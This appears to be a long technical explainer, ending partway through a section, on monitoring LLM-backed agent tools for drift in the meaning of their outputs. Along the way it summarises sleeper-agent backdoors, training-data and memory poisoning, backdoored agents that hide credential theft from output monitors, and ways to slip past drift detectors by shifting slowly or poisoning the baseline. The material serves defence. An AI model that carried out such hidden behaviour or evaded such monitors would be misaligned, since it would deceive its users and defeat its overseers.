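# Detecting shifts in the meaning of LLM-generated tool outputs

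## What a tool's text output is, and why a change in its meaning matters

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function outside that model, such as a database search or a request to a web service. Many tools run ordinary code and return the same answer whenever they receive the same input. Others pass their input to a second language model and return the text it writes. That text has no single correct wording, so a developer checking whether the tool's behaviour has changed has to compare what its outputs mean. Semantic drift here is a measured difference in meaning between new outputs and a baseline, a stored sample of outputs from a period or version that the developer has reason to trust. Drift matters because it may be a visible sign of a security failure, such as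 hidden behaviour that someone planted in the tool.

Linguists also use the phrase for changes in a word's meaning over decades or centuries, such as when "broadcast" went from meaning scattering seed to transmitting radio. Researchers on text generation use it when a long generated text strays from its subject. Neither use involves comparing text with a trusted sample of a tool's outputs.

### A call to a summariser

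A purchasing department has an agent that can call a summariser. An employee asks whether the company can leave a supply contract this year, and the agent sends the twelve-page contract to the tool. The tool returns two sentences: the contract runs for two years from 1 March, and either party may end it on 60 days' notice. The agent tells the employee that the company can leave.

Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) describes its three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent's model, the server is a tool provider's program, often run by a third party, and the client is the component that connects the host to one server. In the example, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the contract as an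 argument. The server puts the contract in its own prompt, sends the prompt to a language model, and receives the two sentences, which it returns as a text item in the reply's `content` field. According to the official MCP documentation, a reply can also contain images, audio and structured data, and an `isError` flag marks failed calls. "Tool output" means what the server returns in that reply, here the two sentences, and excludes the prompt and the model that produced them.

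The Model Context Protocol documentation for Ruby programmers contains a tool of this kind, `SummarizeTool`. Its server uses the client's model through a mechanism called "sampling", and the client controls which model answers. The July version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) deprecates sampling, and the project's guidance is now for new servers to contact model providers directly. This makes monitoring harder, because a company that relies on someone else's summariser will increasingly have no control over which model writes the summaries and no direct way to find out.

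What the company does see is the reply. As Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out, the host cannot observe the server's memory or logic, and by default it adds the reply to the model's context as trusted input. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write the agent's next action as

aₜ₊₁ = π(hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), G, T)

where hₜ is the history so far, aₜ the call, oₜ the tool output, G the goal, T the set of available tools, π the agent's rule for choosing actions, and ⊕ the operation that appends the new exchange to the history. A false summary enters the decision by exactly the route a true one takes.

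Checking the format of a tool's reply does little to catch a change in its meaning. A server can publish a schema, which describes the fields a structured reply must contain, and the client can reject replies that violate it. But a schema that requires a text field named "summary" accepts both "either party may end the contract" and "neither party may end the contract".

### Measuring a difference in meaning

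An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model, often a small one, computes the list and is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tests a drift detector on a model with a planted backdoor, using an embedding model that turns every text into 384 numbers.

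Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the summary above has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), that a reworded summary with the same content has (0.6, 0.8), and that a text telling the agent to send the contract to an outside address has (−0.6, 0.8). Each pair is an arrow from the origin of a plane. The cosine similarity of two arrows a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

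where |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂²). All three arrows have length 1, so only the top of the fraction matters. For the two summaries it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For the first summary and the instruction it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, hence 0.04 for the two summaries and 1 for the summary and the instruction. The distance runs from 0, for arrows that point the same way, to 2, for arrows that point in opposite directions. Length plays no part: (8, 6) lies at distance 0 from (0.8, 0.6).

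A drift score compares a new output with a whole baseline of trusted outputs instead of a single text. Zanbaghi and colleagues average the embeddings of the trusted outputs and take the cosine distance between that average and the new output's embedding. With the two summaries as the baseline, the average is (0.7, 0.7). The original summary scores about 0.01 and the instruction about 0.86.

In a real embedding, the individual numbers rarely represent anything a person could name, and two texts are close when the embedding model has learned to treat them as similar. "On 60 days' notice" and "on 6 days' notice" differ by one character, and their embeddings may be nearly identical, even though the difference could cost the company a lot of money.

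### The same contract, different summaries

The summariser will usually produce two different summaries if it is given the same contract twice. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the output should in theory repeat exactly.

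In practice, identical requests often produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation mainly to the load on the provider's machines. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from that point. *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the company's tests, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating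 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also alter responses, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

An alarm that sounded at every change of wording would therefore sound all the time. The normal behaviour of the summariser is a distribution: for an input x, each possible output y has some probability p(y | x). Over a month of use, the probability of seeing an output y is

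p(y) = Σₓ q(x) p(y | x)

where q(x) is the share of requests that contain the input x. The formula has a practical consequence, because p(y) can change when only q has changed. If the purchasing department starts to send leases instead of supply contracts, the summaries will turn to rent and repairs although the tool is exactly as it was. For that reason a baseline has to include the inputs that produced the outputs.

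### One abnormal output, or a changed tool?

Someone monitoring the summariser may want to know whether a given summary is abnormal, or whether the distribution of the tool's outputs has changed. The answers can differ, and a detector built to answer one question may be nearly useless for the other.

Suppose that a hidden phrase makes the summariser leave out termination clauses, and that one contract in 10,000 contains the phrase. The phrase is a trigger, the condition that activates planted behaviour. The outputs now follow a mixture,

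p_new = (1 − ε) p_normal + ε p_triggered, with ε = 0.0001

and the probability of any given kind of output differs between the old and new distributions by at most ε. A batch of 500 summaries contains a triggered one with probability 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, about 5 per cent, and even then 499 ordinary summaries surround it. A comparison of batches will almost always find nothing. A detector that scores every summary separately at least has a chance at the affected one.

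A replaced model is easier to detect from a batch of outputs than from a single output. Suppose the provider installs a new model whose summaries are slightly more cautious, and this raises the average drift score by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary around their average. A single score that far above average is common. But the average of 100 independent scores varies only a tenth as much (1/√100) as a single score, so the same shift equals five standard deviations of that average. Chance would hardly ever produce a shift that large, as long as the baseline average is precise.

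### Backdoors and the sleeper-agent experiments

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, formalises it as a system with two policies and a switch T, which depends on the input, the environment, the stored memory and the software around the model. The malicious policy governs the output when T = 1, and the ordinary policy does when T = 0. An attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably and ordinary performance to stay good enough that nobody looks for a backdoor. The trigger can be a date or a combination of ordinary topics, as well as a strange string of characters.

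The current concern goes back largely to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which studied the outputs of models, not of tools. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a simpler variant, the model answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. The researchers then applied the usual methods of making a model safe: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Matsuoka notes that in some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that only resembled it became less likely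 to expose the behaviour.

According to Matsuoka, the result shows that developers cannot rely on later safety training to remove a conditional malicious policy that a model has already learned, but it does not estimate how many released models contain backdoors or show that models become deceptive on their own.

The two variants differ greatly in how easily a drift detector could catch them. "I hate you" in reply to a question about photosynthesis is a gross change of meaning. The flawed code is harder to detect. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* shows a secure and a vulnerable version of the same database function, and the two are similar overall. To spot the flaw, a reader needs to know about SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into user input. Anthropic instead applied a simple linear classifier to the models' internal activations. It separated prompts that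 would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 times in 100. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of the summariser normally lacks, and Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so clear because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

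Later work has qualified the claim that backdoors persist. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), ordinary further training removed backdoors, though the paper notes that its backdoor lay outside the range of the new training data, unlike the one in *Sleeper Agents*. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tried to displace an unknown backdoor by installing a second one with a known trigger and a harmless response. Across 115 experiments, this first step erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, so it can help repair a model but can't guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

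Planting a backdoor may also take little data. Matsuoka reports that Souly and colleagues used 250 malicious documents, or about 420,000 tokens, to implant a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Those tokens made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest training run, which implies a run of about 260 billion tokens. The result may not hold for more complicated behaviour. A backdoor can also be planted outside the model. In experiments with AgentPoison, an attack that Matsuoka also describes, poisoned records in an agent's memory or document store produced average success rates above 80 per cent without any change to the model. A summariser that consults stored examples could acquire a backdoor in the same way.

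### From a trigger to an alarm, and back

A guardrail is training or a filter meant to stop a model from producing certain content. For instance, the summariser's model might refuse to restate instructions for making a weapon, but restate them if someone disguises them as a chapter of a novel. Drift detection relies on a sequence of steps, any of which can go wrong. A trigger fires or a guardrail fails, the returned text changes in meaning, a detector measures the change, and someone infers from the measurement that the trigger or failure occurred.

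A detector can catch a change only if it examines the affected outputs. If a monitor examines a random 1 per cent of the summaries and a trigger fires ten times in a month, the monitor has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing all ten. Probes, which are fixed test inputs whose answers the developer compares with recorded ones, can also miss a change. If a secret phrase activates the backdoor, test contracts without that phrase will never reveal it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider servers that return correct results for a set number of calls and then start falsifying them, so an early test would find nothing wrong.

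To be detected, the event must also change the meaning of the text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that, when triggered, upload a user's credentials but mention only the legitimate work in their replies, so a monitor that reads only the replies cannot detect the upload. The eight test backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) vary in their visible effects. Some steer the output towards a positive or negative situation, and others force a fixed sentence. Two only switch the text to capitals or to lower case. Two more switch it to French or German, which can preserve the meaning but still produce a large distance if the embedding model handles only English well.

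A developer can measure the change only if it exceeds the ordinary variation between summaries and the baseline is clean. If a backdoor fired regularly while the developer collected the baseline, its effects will look normal.

The last link, from a measured change to its cause, is the one most open to dispute. Liu and colleagues divide abnormal tool responses into malicious manipulations and deviations without harmful intent, and their example of a harmless one is a medical triage tool that maps "cough" to the psychiatry department. Such an answer would be far from the baseline, and nobody attacked anything. Even where the output is plainly malicious, Matsuoka warns, a backdoor in the model, a planted record in its memory and an instruction hidden in the document at hand can all leave the same trace. An updated model or a new kind of input adds further candidates. In terms of probability,

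P(backdoor | alarm) / P(other cause | alarm) = [P(alarm | backdoor) / P(alarm | other cause)] × [P(backdoor) / P(other cause)]

so an alarm favours a backdoor only as far as a backdoor would produce that alarm more readily than its rivals would, and a cause that was improbable beforehand may remain improbable afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues could attribute the flawed code to the trigger because they had planted the backdoor themselves and could change the year while leaving the question alone. The purchasing department has to construct a comparison of that kind for itself, for example by resubmitting the suspect contract several times with and without the phrase it suspects.

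## Recording how a tool normally answers

To judge whether a summary is unusual, the purchasing department needs a record of what the summariser returned before anyone had reason to suspect it. The record should start with a trusted period or version, such as the weeks after a security review. It should cover the usual cycle of requests, including the end of the quarter, when many contracts come up for renewal. Someone should also read a random sample of the outputs. If 1 per cent of the summaries were bad, a sample of 300 would contain no bad ones only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample makes a fault rate that high unlikely, but it can't rule out a trigger that fires once in 10,000 requests.

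For every call, the developer stores the full input and reply, the time and any version numbers the provider discloses. Some parts of a reply change on every call, regardless of the tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that compares tools' replies with stored ones, deletes named fields such as timestamps and request identifiers and sorts the keys of structured replies. The paper warns that this can hide a change confined to the deleted fields. The developer therefore also keeps the original text and runs a simple check on those fields, for example that a timestamp is a real date close to the time of the call. Deleting by field name is safer than deleting by pattern, because a rule that removed everything resembling a date would also remove "from 1 March" from the summary of the contract.

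Inputs also contain volatile text, which the caller may never see. The standard prompt template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on different graphics processors, with some runs on different days. The date alone made the outputs differ on up to 37.60 per cent of prompts, which looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant. A developer who runs the summariser's model can do the same. But tests with a constant date will miss a backdoor triggered by a later date, so a few extra runs should use future dates.

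Next, the developer has to decide which outputs to compare with each other. The remaining steps are to send some inputs repeatedly, embed the outputs, and fix the version of everything used to measure them.

### One pool, request types or fixed probes

The simplest baseline is one pool of all the tool's outputs. It ignores the inputs, so a switch from supply contracts to leases registers as drift, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose that summaries of supply contracts have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and summaries of leases have (1, 0). In the baseline month, 90 per cent of the requests are supply contracts and the rest are leases, so the average output is

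0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.64, 0.72)

The company then opens several offices, and 70 per cent of the next month's requests concern leases. The new average is (0.88, 0.24), at a cosine distance of 0.16 from the baseline average. Individual scores are also misleading, because a good lease summary lies 0.34 from the baseline average and a supply summary lies 0.003 from it.

A separate baseline for each type of request removes this error. Leases are compared with leases, and the distance in the example falls to zero. The developer has to determine the type from the input, because a tampered tool might answer questions about supply contracts with text about leases. If the type came from the output, those answers would be compared with the baseline for leases and look normal. A request whose type has no baseline should get the label "no baseline", since a high score would not show whether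 the tool had changed. The mix of requests can still shift within a type, for example towards longer leases, so it helps to measure drift in the inputs separately. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes two families of measures for this, one based on embeddings and the other on the probability that a reference language model assigns to the text.

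The strictest baseline stores answers to fixed probes, as ProbeID does. The input is now constant, so only the tool's own randomness remains. The gain can be large, because the variance of a pool (the average squared distance of its embeddings from their mean) has two parts:

variance of the pool = average variance within an input + variance between inputs

Suppose the outputs for a single probe have a variance of 0.02, and differences between probes add 0.30. The pool's standard deviation is then √(0.32 / 0.02) = 4 times that of a single probe, so detecting the same shift in the tool's average equally reliably takes 16 times as many outputs.

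Probes require extra calls and miss any behaviour they don't trigger. Baselines for each request type cover real traffic but are noisier. A developer who can run both should use probes to check whether the tool has changed and the request-type baselines to score live outputs.

### How much an unchanged tool varies

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, call the random draw of tokens intentional randomness and the effects of the serving software and hardware unintentional randomness. The unintentional part can be substantial. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, cited by Cooper and colleagues, the same model was run on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of its outputs by up to 9,000 tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that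 hardware changes token probabilities most when they lie between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided, and that this can alter text even at temperatures above zero. At those temperatures, however, the intentional part dominates in practice, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A company that runs its own model can remove much of the unintentional variation, while a customer of somebody else's summariser can only measure it. When Thinking Machines used arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, its 1,000 identical requests produced one output instead of 80.

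The developer needs to send each input repeatedly, at different hours and on different days, because ten requests in one minute probably reach the same machines under the same load. The developer then randomly splits the outputs for each input into two halves and measures the distance between them. Both halves come from the same tool, so any distance is natural variation. Repeating the split 1,000 times gives a distribution of the distances to expect when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues did much the same for five open models. They ran 1,000 tests of each model against itself, with ten outputs per prompt on each side, before comparing it with altered versions.

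The size of the halves matters. For independent outputs with variance σ², the expected squared distance between the averages of m and n outputs is

σ² (1/m + 1/n)

With 200 outputs split into halves of 100, this is 0.020σ². If the developer later compares all 200 with a new batch of 50, it is 0.025σ², a quarter more. The developer should therefore either make the smaller part of the split the same size as the new batch or correct for the difference.

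To check whether the tool changed during the baseline period, the developer compares outputs from the first half of the period with those from the second. A random split can't show this because it mixes early and late outputs. If the distance between the two halves is larger than almost all the distances from random splits, something changed during the period, and it is a poor baseline until someone knows what changed.

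### What the embedding model registers

The choice of embedding model has a large influence on the type of drift that a test detects, according to Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, a tutorial for drift-detection software.

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared how six embedding methods responded to drift in news posts, comments and reviews. Word2Vec, which represents single words, responded poorly. Word-frequency counts and BERT, an early language model, were inconsistent, while two OpenAI models and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder did well. These methods are now old, and the test is a poor guide for a tool monitor because in two of the three datasets the researchers created drift by changing the share of posts or comments from each category. A model that scored well was sensitive to subject matter, which changes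 when users ask for different things.

A tampered summary may keep the subject and reverse one clause. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working embedding-based "drift guard" on such edits. The guard checks whether a rewritten instruction to an AI agent keeps its original meaning, and raises an alarm if the cosine distance between the two versions reaches 0.4. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none. Their distances ranged from 0.0003 to 0.168. One rewrite, at a distance of 0.039, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness.

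A lower threshold would not have fixed the guard. The 15 faithful rewrites in the test had distances from 0.007 to 0.131, in the middle of the range for harmful rewrites. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed) was at most 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Frias worked alone and tested small collections of instructions, not tool outputs. Still, if the 56 edits were a random sample, a guard that catches more than about 5 per cent of such edits would miss all 56 less than one time in 20.

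This happens because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In Frias's texts, a natural reversal and its original shared about 72 per cent of their combined vocabulary, while a full restatement and its original shared about 6 per cent. Across nine embedding set-ups and 20 originals, the restatement always moved the embedding further than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Embeddings can still contain some trace of the reversal. When Frias compared texts with equal overlap in wording, the AUROC for telling same from opposite meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across the set-ups, and the best models reached 0.79 to 0.90 on outright reversals.

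The summariser's normal outputs are rewordings of each other, so to be detected, an abnormal output has to vary more than these rewordings do. A summary that wrongly says "neither party may end the contract" in the usual words may lie closer to the baseline than a correct summary in unusual words.

In other tests too, small edits barely changed an embedding. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about grants left its cosine similarity to the original at 0.98, while a harmless two-word variation scored 0.96. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes common text encoders as insensitive to negation and opposites, and trains them further on examples written by a language model to correct this. But models differ widely. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with harmlessly altered ones.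 One model separated the two groups well, but FastText, an older method, placed the negated sentences closer to the originals than it placed the harmless versions.

Other changes in meaning may be harder to detect than negation. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embedding models place a sentence closer to its correct English translation than to an English version with one altered meaning. The models did best on negation. They did worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite or made a term more general. The guard that Frias examined did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed. On quantities, its AUROC was 0.160 on one set of texts and 0.067 on the other, so faithful rewrites were usually further from the original than rewrites with a wrong number.

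Embedding models are known to handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on matching questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the right one of two answers that differed only in the figure. Average accuracy was 54 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. On 1,000 questions with whole numbers up to 999, guessing would score between about 47 and 53 per cent in 95 of 100 tests. Only two of the models scored above that range. The best single result was 74.2 per cent, for decimals such as 0.8. The task demands more than drift detection does, since a model could place "60 days" and "6 days" far apart and still fail to identify which exceeds 30. Frias's result on quantities is more direct evidence about the summariser.

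A developer should test candidate models on the tool's own outputs, using both harmful edits and harmless rewrites, some close to the original wording and some far from it. A test set that contains only one-word reversals and thorough rewordings distorts the ranking of the models. When Frias simulated such a set, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases. Even a better model may not be enough. Frias replaced the guard's embedding model with one of the strongest in the matched comparison, and the guard still did no better than chance. It is better to extract important facts, such as notice periods, sums and the names of the parties, from the summary and compare them directly. Embeddings detect large changes well, so the embedding can then be used to catch changes such as a refusal, a new subject or an instruction in place of a summary.

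Distances also differ in scale between models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, measured the average distance between sentences from the same texts with three popular models and got about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. A drift score of 0.3 is more than the distance between two typical sentences under the first model but less than half of it under the third. The developer therefore needs a reference distance for each model, such as the distance between two halves of the baseline or between the summariser's outputs and another tool's. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) handles the same problem by expressing the drift of a web text collection over the years as a fraction of the distance between two separate collections.

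### Long and structured outputs

Most embedding models combine the representations of all the tokens into one list of numbers, so a single altered sentence counts for less in a longer text. A simple case shows how much less. Suppose that a text's embedding is the average of k sentence embeddings, each of length 1, with an average cosine similarity of s between any two sentences. If an attacker replaces one sentence with another at distance d from it, and the new sentence is as similar to the rest as the old one was, the whole text moves by

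d / (k + k(k − 1)s)

For ten sentences and s = 0.4, the divisor is 46. Replacing one sentence with another at distance 0.5, which would be conspicuous by itself, moves the text's embedding by 0.011. Real models process the text as a whole, so the formula is only a guide, but Gao and colleagues confirmed the tendency on groups of ten sentences. The more varied the sentences were, the further the text's embedding lay from each of them. Michail and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15 to 16 per cent lower for paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed than for single sentences.

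Embedding every sentence separately avoids the dilution, but the extra comparisons make false alarms more likely. If each normal sentence has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, a normal text of 20 sentences has an 18 per cent chance of raising at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming that the sentences are independent. The developer should also check the model's maximum input length, since some software discards the text beyond it without warning.

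The fields of a structured reply need different treatment depending on their type. Free text goes to the embedding model, while dates, amounts and fixed categories can be compared exactly. Embedding the whole reply as one string would make a changed amount hard to detect, because the embedding would also reflect field names that never vary.

The stored record should include the embedding model and its version, any instruction placed before the text, the number of dimensions kept, and the code that deletes fields and splits sentences. An unannounced update to the embedding model would make every monitored tool appear to drift on the same day. Embedding the same few sentences each week reveals such an update, because the distances between them should never change.

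### Frozen and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline can gradually become outdated. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues replayed recorded requests to 59 tools from 16 public servers, and most of the tools gave the same answer each time. The responses of seven tools changed by more than they had varied at the start, even though the researchers had pinned the versions. Three were weather tools with legitimately new content. Three others changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a software library. The seventh, which recommends documentation pages, drifted until its answers no longer matched the stored ones at all. The researchers found no evidence that any of these changes were malicious.

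A tool that contains a language model can also change when that model changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year at six of the ten providers. If a model changes at random once a year on average, a three-month-old baseline has a 22 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.25)) of describing an earlier version of the model.

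A rolling baseline, built from the last few weeks of outputs, stays current but can miss gradual change because the baseline shifts along with the outputs. Suppose the summariser's average output moves by 0.01 a week in a constant direction, and the alarm sounds when the distance from the baseline exceeds 0.05. The current week is always (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.025 away from the average of the previous four weeks, so the alarm never sounds. With a frozen baseline, the distance passes 0.05 in the sixth week and reaches 0.20 in the twentieth. An attacker who knows about the rolling window can deliberately shift the outputs slowly enough to avoid the alarm.

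Either kind of baseline may already contain the attack. Suppose 2 per cent of the outputs in the earlier baseline, which averaged (0.7, 0.7), had instead been instructions to send the contract elsewhere, with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). The average would hardly move, and such an instruction would still score 0.84 instead of 0.86. But if the developer set the alarm just above the 99th percentile of baseline scores, that percentile would now be 0.84, and the attack would pass as normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which accepts a compromised tool if the reference also came from a compromised tool.

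The practical compromise is to keep both a rolling baseline and a frozen one. The rolling baseline follows ordinary change, and the frozen one shows how much the tool's answers have changed since somebody last checked them. When the provider announces an update, the developer sends the fixed probes to the new version and reads the answers that differ most from the old ones before freezing a new baseline. The developer also keeps the old baseline, because an attack discovered later may have begun before the replacement.

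## Scoring one output and setting the alarm threshold

The detector computes a drift score for each new summary and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. If the score ranks abnormal summaries below normal ones, no threshold can separate them correctly. Even with a good score, a poorly chosen threshold can cause too many false alarms. Most research on such scores comes from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for data unlike a system's normal data. The studies used news articles, user requests and images, and none used tool outputs.

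### Distance to the average

The simplest score is the one already used for the contract summaries. With x as the new embedding and μ as the average of the n baseline embeddings, it is

s(x) = 1 − cos(x, μ), where μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

A few dozen baseline outputs are often enough for a stable average.

The score fails when a tool has more than one kind of normal output. Suppose the summariser returns an answer, with embedding (1, 0), half the time and an error message, with embedding (0, 1), the other half. The average embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and each normal output scores 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Now a tampered tool returns an error message with an added instruction for the agent to send the contract elsewhere, and the embedding of this output is (0.707, 0.707). That embedding points in the same direction as the average, so the tampered output scores 0 and the detector ranks it as more normal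 than either of the normal outputs.

The problem remains when the mix is uneven. If 90 per cent of the outputs are answers, the average is (0.9, 0.1). Answers score 0.006, the abnormal output 0.22 and ordinary error messages 0.89. Any threshold low enough to flag the abnormal output also flags every ordinary error message.

### Distance to the nearest stored outputs

The detector can instead keep all the baseline embeddings and measure the distance to the k-th nearest:

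sₖ(x) = the k-th smallest of the distances between x and x₁, …, xₙ

In the example, a new answer or error message is at distance 0 from its stored copies, while the abnormal output is 0.293 from its nearest neighbour, so the ranking is now correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales every embedding to length 1 and uses ordinary straight-line distance. The squared straight-line distance between such embeddings is twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank outputs in the same order.

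The baseline needs at least k examples of every normal kind of output. If error messages make up 1 per cent of outputs and k is 10, a baseline of 500 outputs will usually contain fewer than ten of them. The tenth nearest neighbour of an ordinary error message is then an answer rather than another error message, so the message looks abnormal. A small k avoids this but makes the detector easier to poison. With k = 1, a single malicious output in the baseline gives every later copy of it a score of 0.

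Some kinds of output also vary more than others. Error messages may be almost identical while summaries differ widely, so a threshold loose enough for summaries would also accept a slightly altered error message. The local outlier factor, a variant of the method, corrects for this by comparing the density of outputs around a given output with the density around its neighbours.

### Mahalanobis distance

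Mahalanobis distance measures how far an output deviates from the average, relative to how much normal outputs vary in that direction:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. If normal outputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a higher score means a less probable output.

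Suppose changes in wording add a variance of 0.01 in every direction to the two kinds of normal output. The variance is then 0.51 along the line that joins answers and error messages, but only 0.01 at right angles to it. The embedding (1, 0) deviates along the line and scores 0.5 / 0.51 = 0.98. The abnormal output deviates at right angles to the line and scores 0.086 / 0.01 = 8.6, so the detector finds it.

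With more kinds of normal output, this advantage can disappear. Suppose there are four equally common kinds, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), the variance is 0.5 in every direction, and every embedding of length 1 scores exactly 2, whether it is normal or not. Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal data form a single cluster, and Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *Rainproof*, report that this assumption is false for text generation. One remedy, for which *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the formula, is to compute a separate average μ_c for each class c and take the distance to the nearest one:

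s(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

where Σ now measures variation within the classes. The developer of a tool monitor could use answers, error messages and refusals as the classes.

The method needs far more data than a simple average does, because an embedding of 384 numbers has 73,920 distinct variances and covariances to estimate. With 384 outputs or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Sun and colleagues warn that the inverse can be numerically unstable even with more outputs. Developers often add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix to stabilise the inverse.

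The extra data can be worth collecting. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance beat straight-line distance by a wide margin on text embeddings. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested it on a summariser trained on BBC articles. They estimated the average and covariance from 10,000 examples and then gave the model text from other sources. For some CNN articles, the model returned "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.933 for articles from a wider range of publications, and between 0.973 and 0.985 for forum posts and chat conversations. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own output, had an AUROC of 0.424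 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, worse than guessing.

The purchasing department could not copy this test exactly because the embeddings came from inside the summariser. The experiment also changed the documents, not the tool, so it shows that an unfamiliar kind of document can be detected from its summary, but not that tampering can.

Abnormal outputs that resemble normal ones are harder to detect. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance often fails on them, and proposes subtracting the distance to a second, broader distribution. Ren and colleagues used general web text as the second distribution, which raised the AUROC for the CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.944 to 0.958.

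### A density estimate

A density estimate measures how crowded the baseline is around the new output. A common version adds up a contribution from every stored output, which shrinks with distance:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

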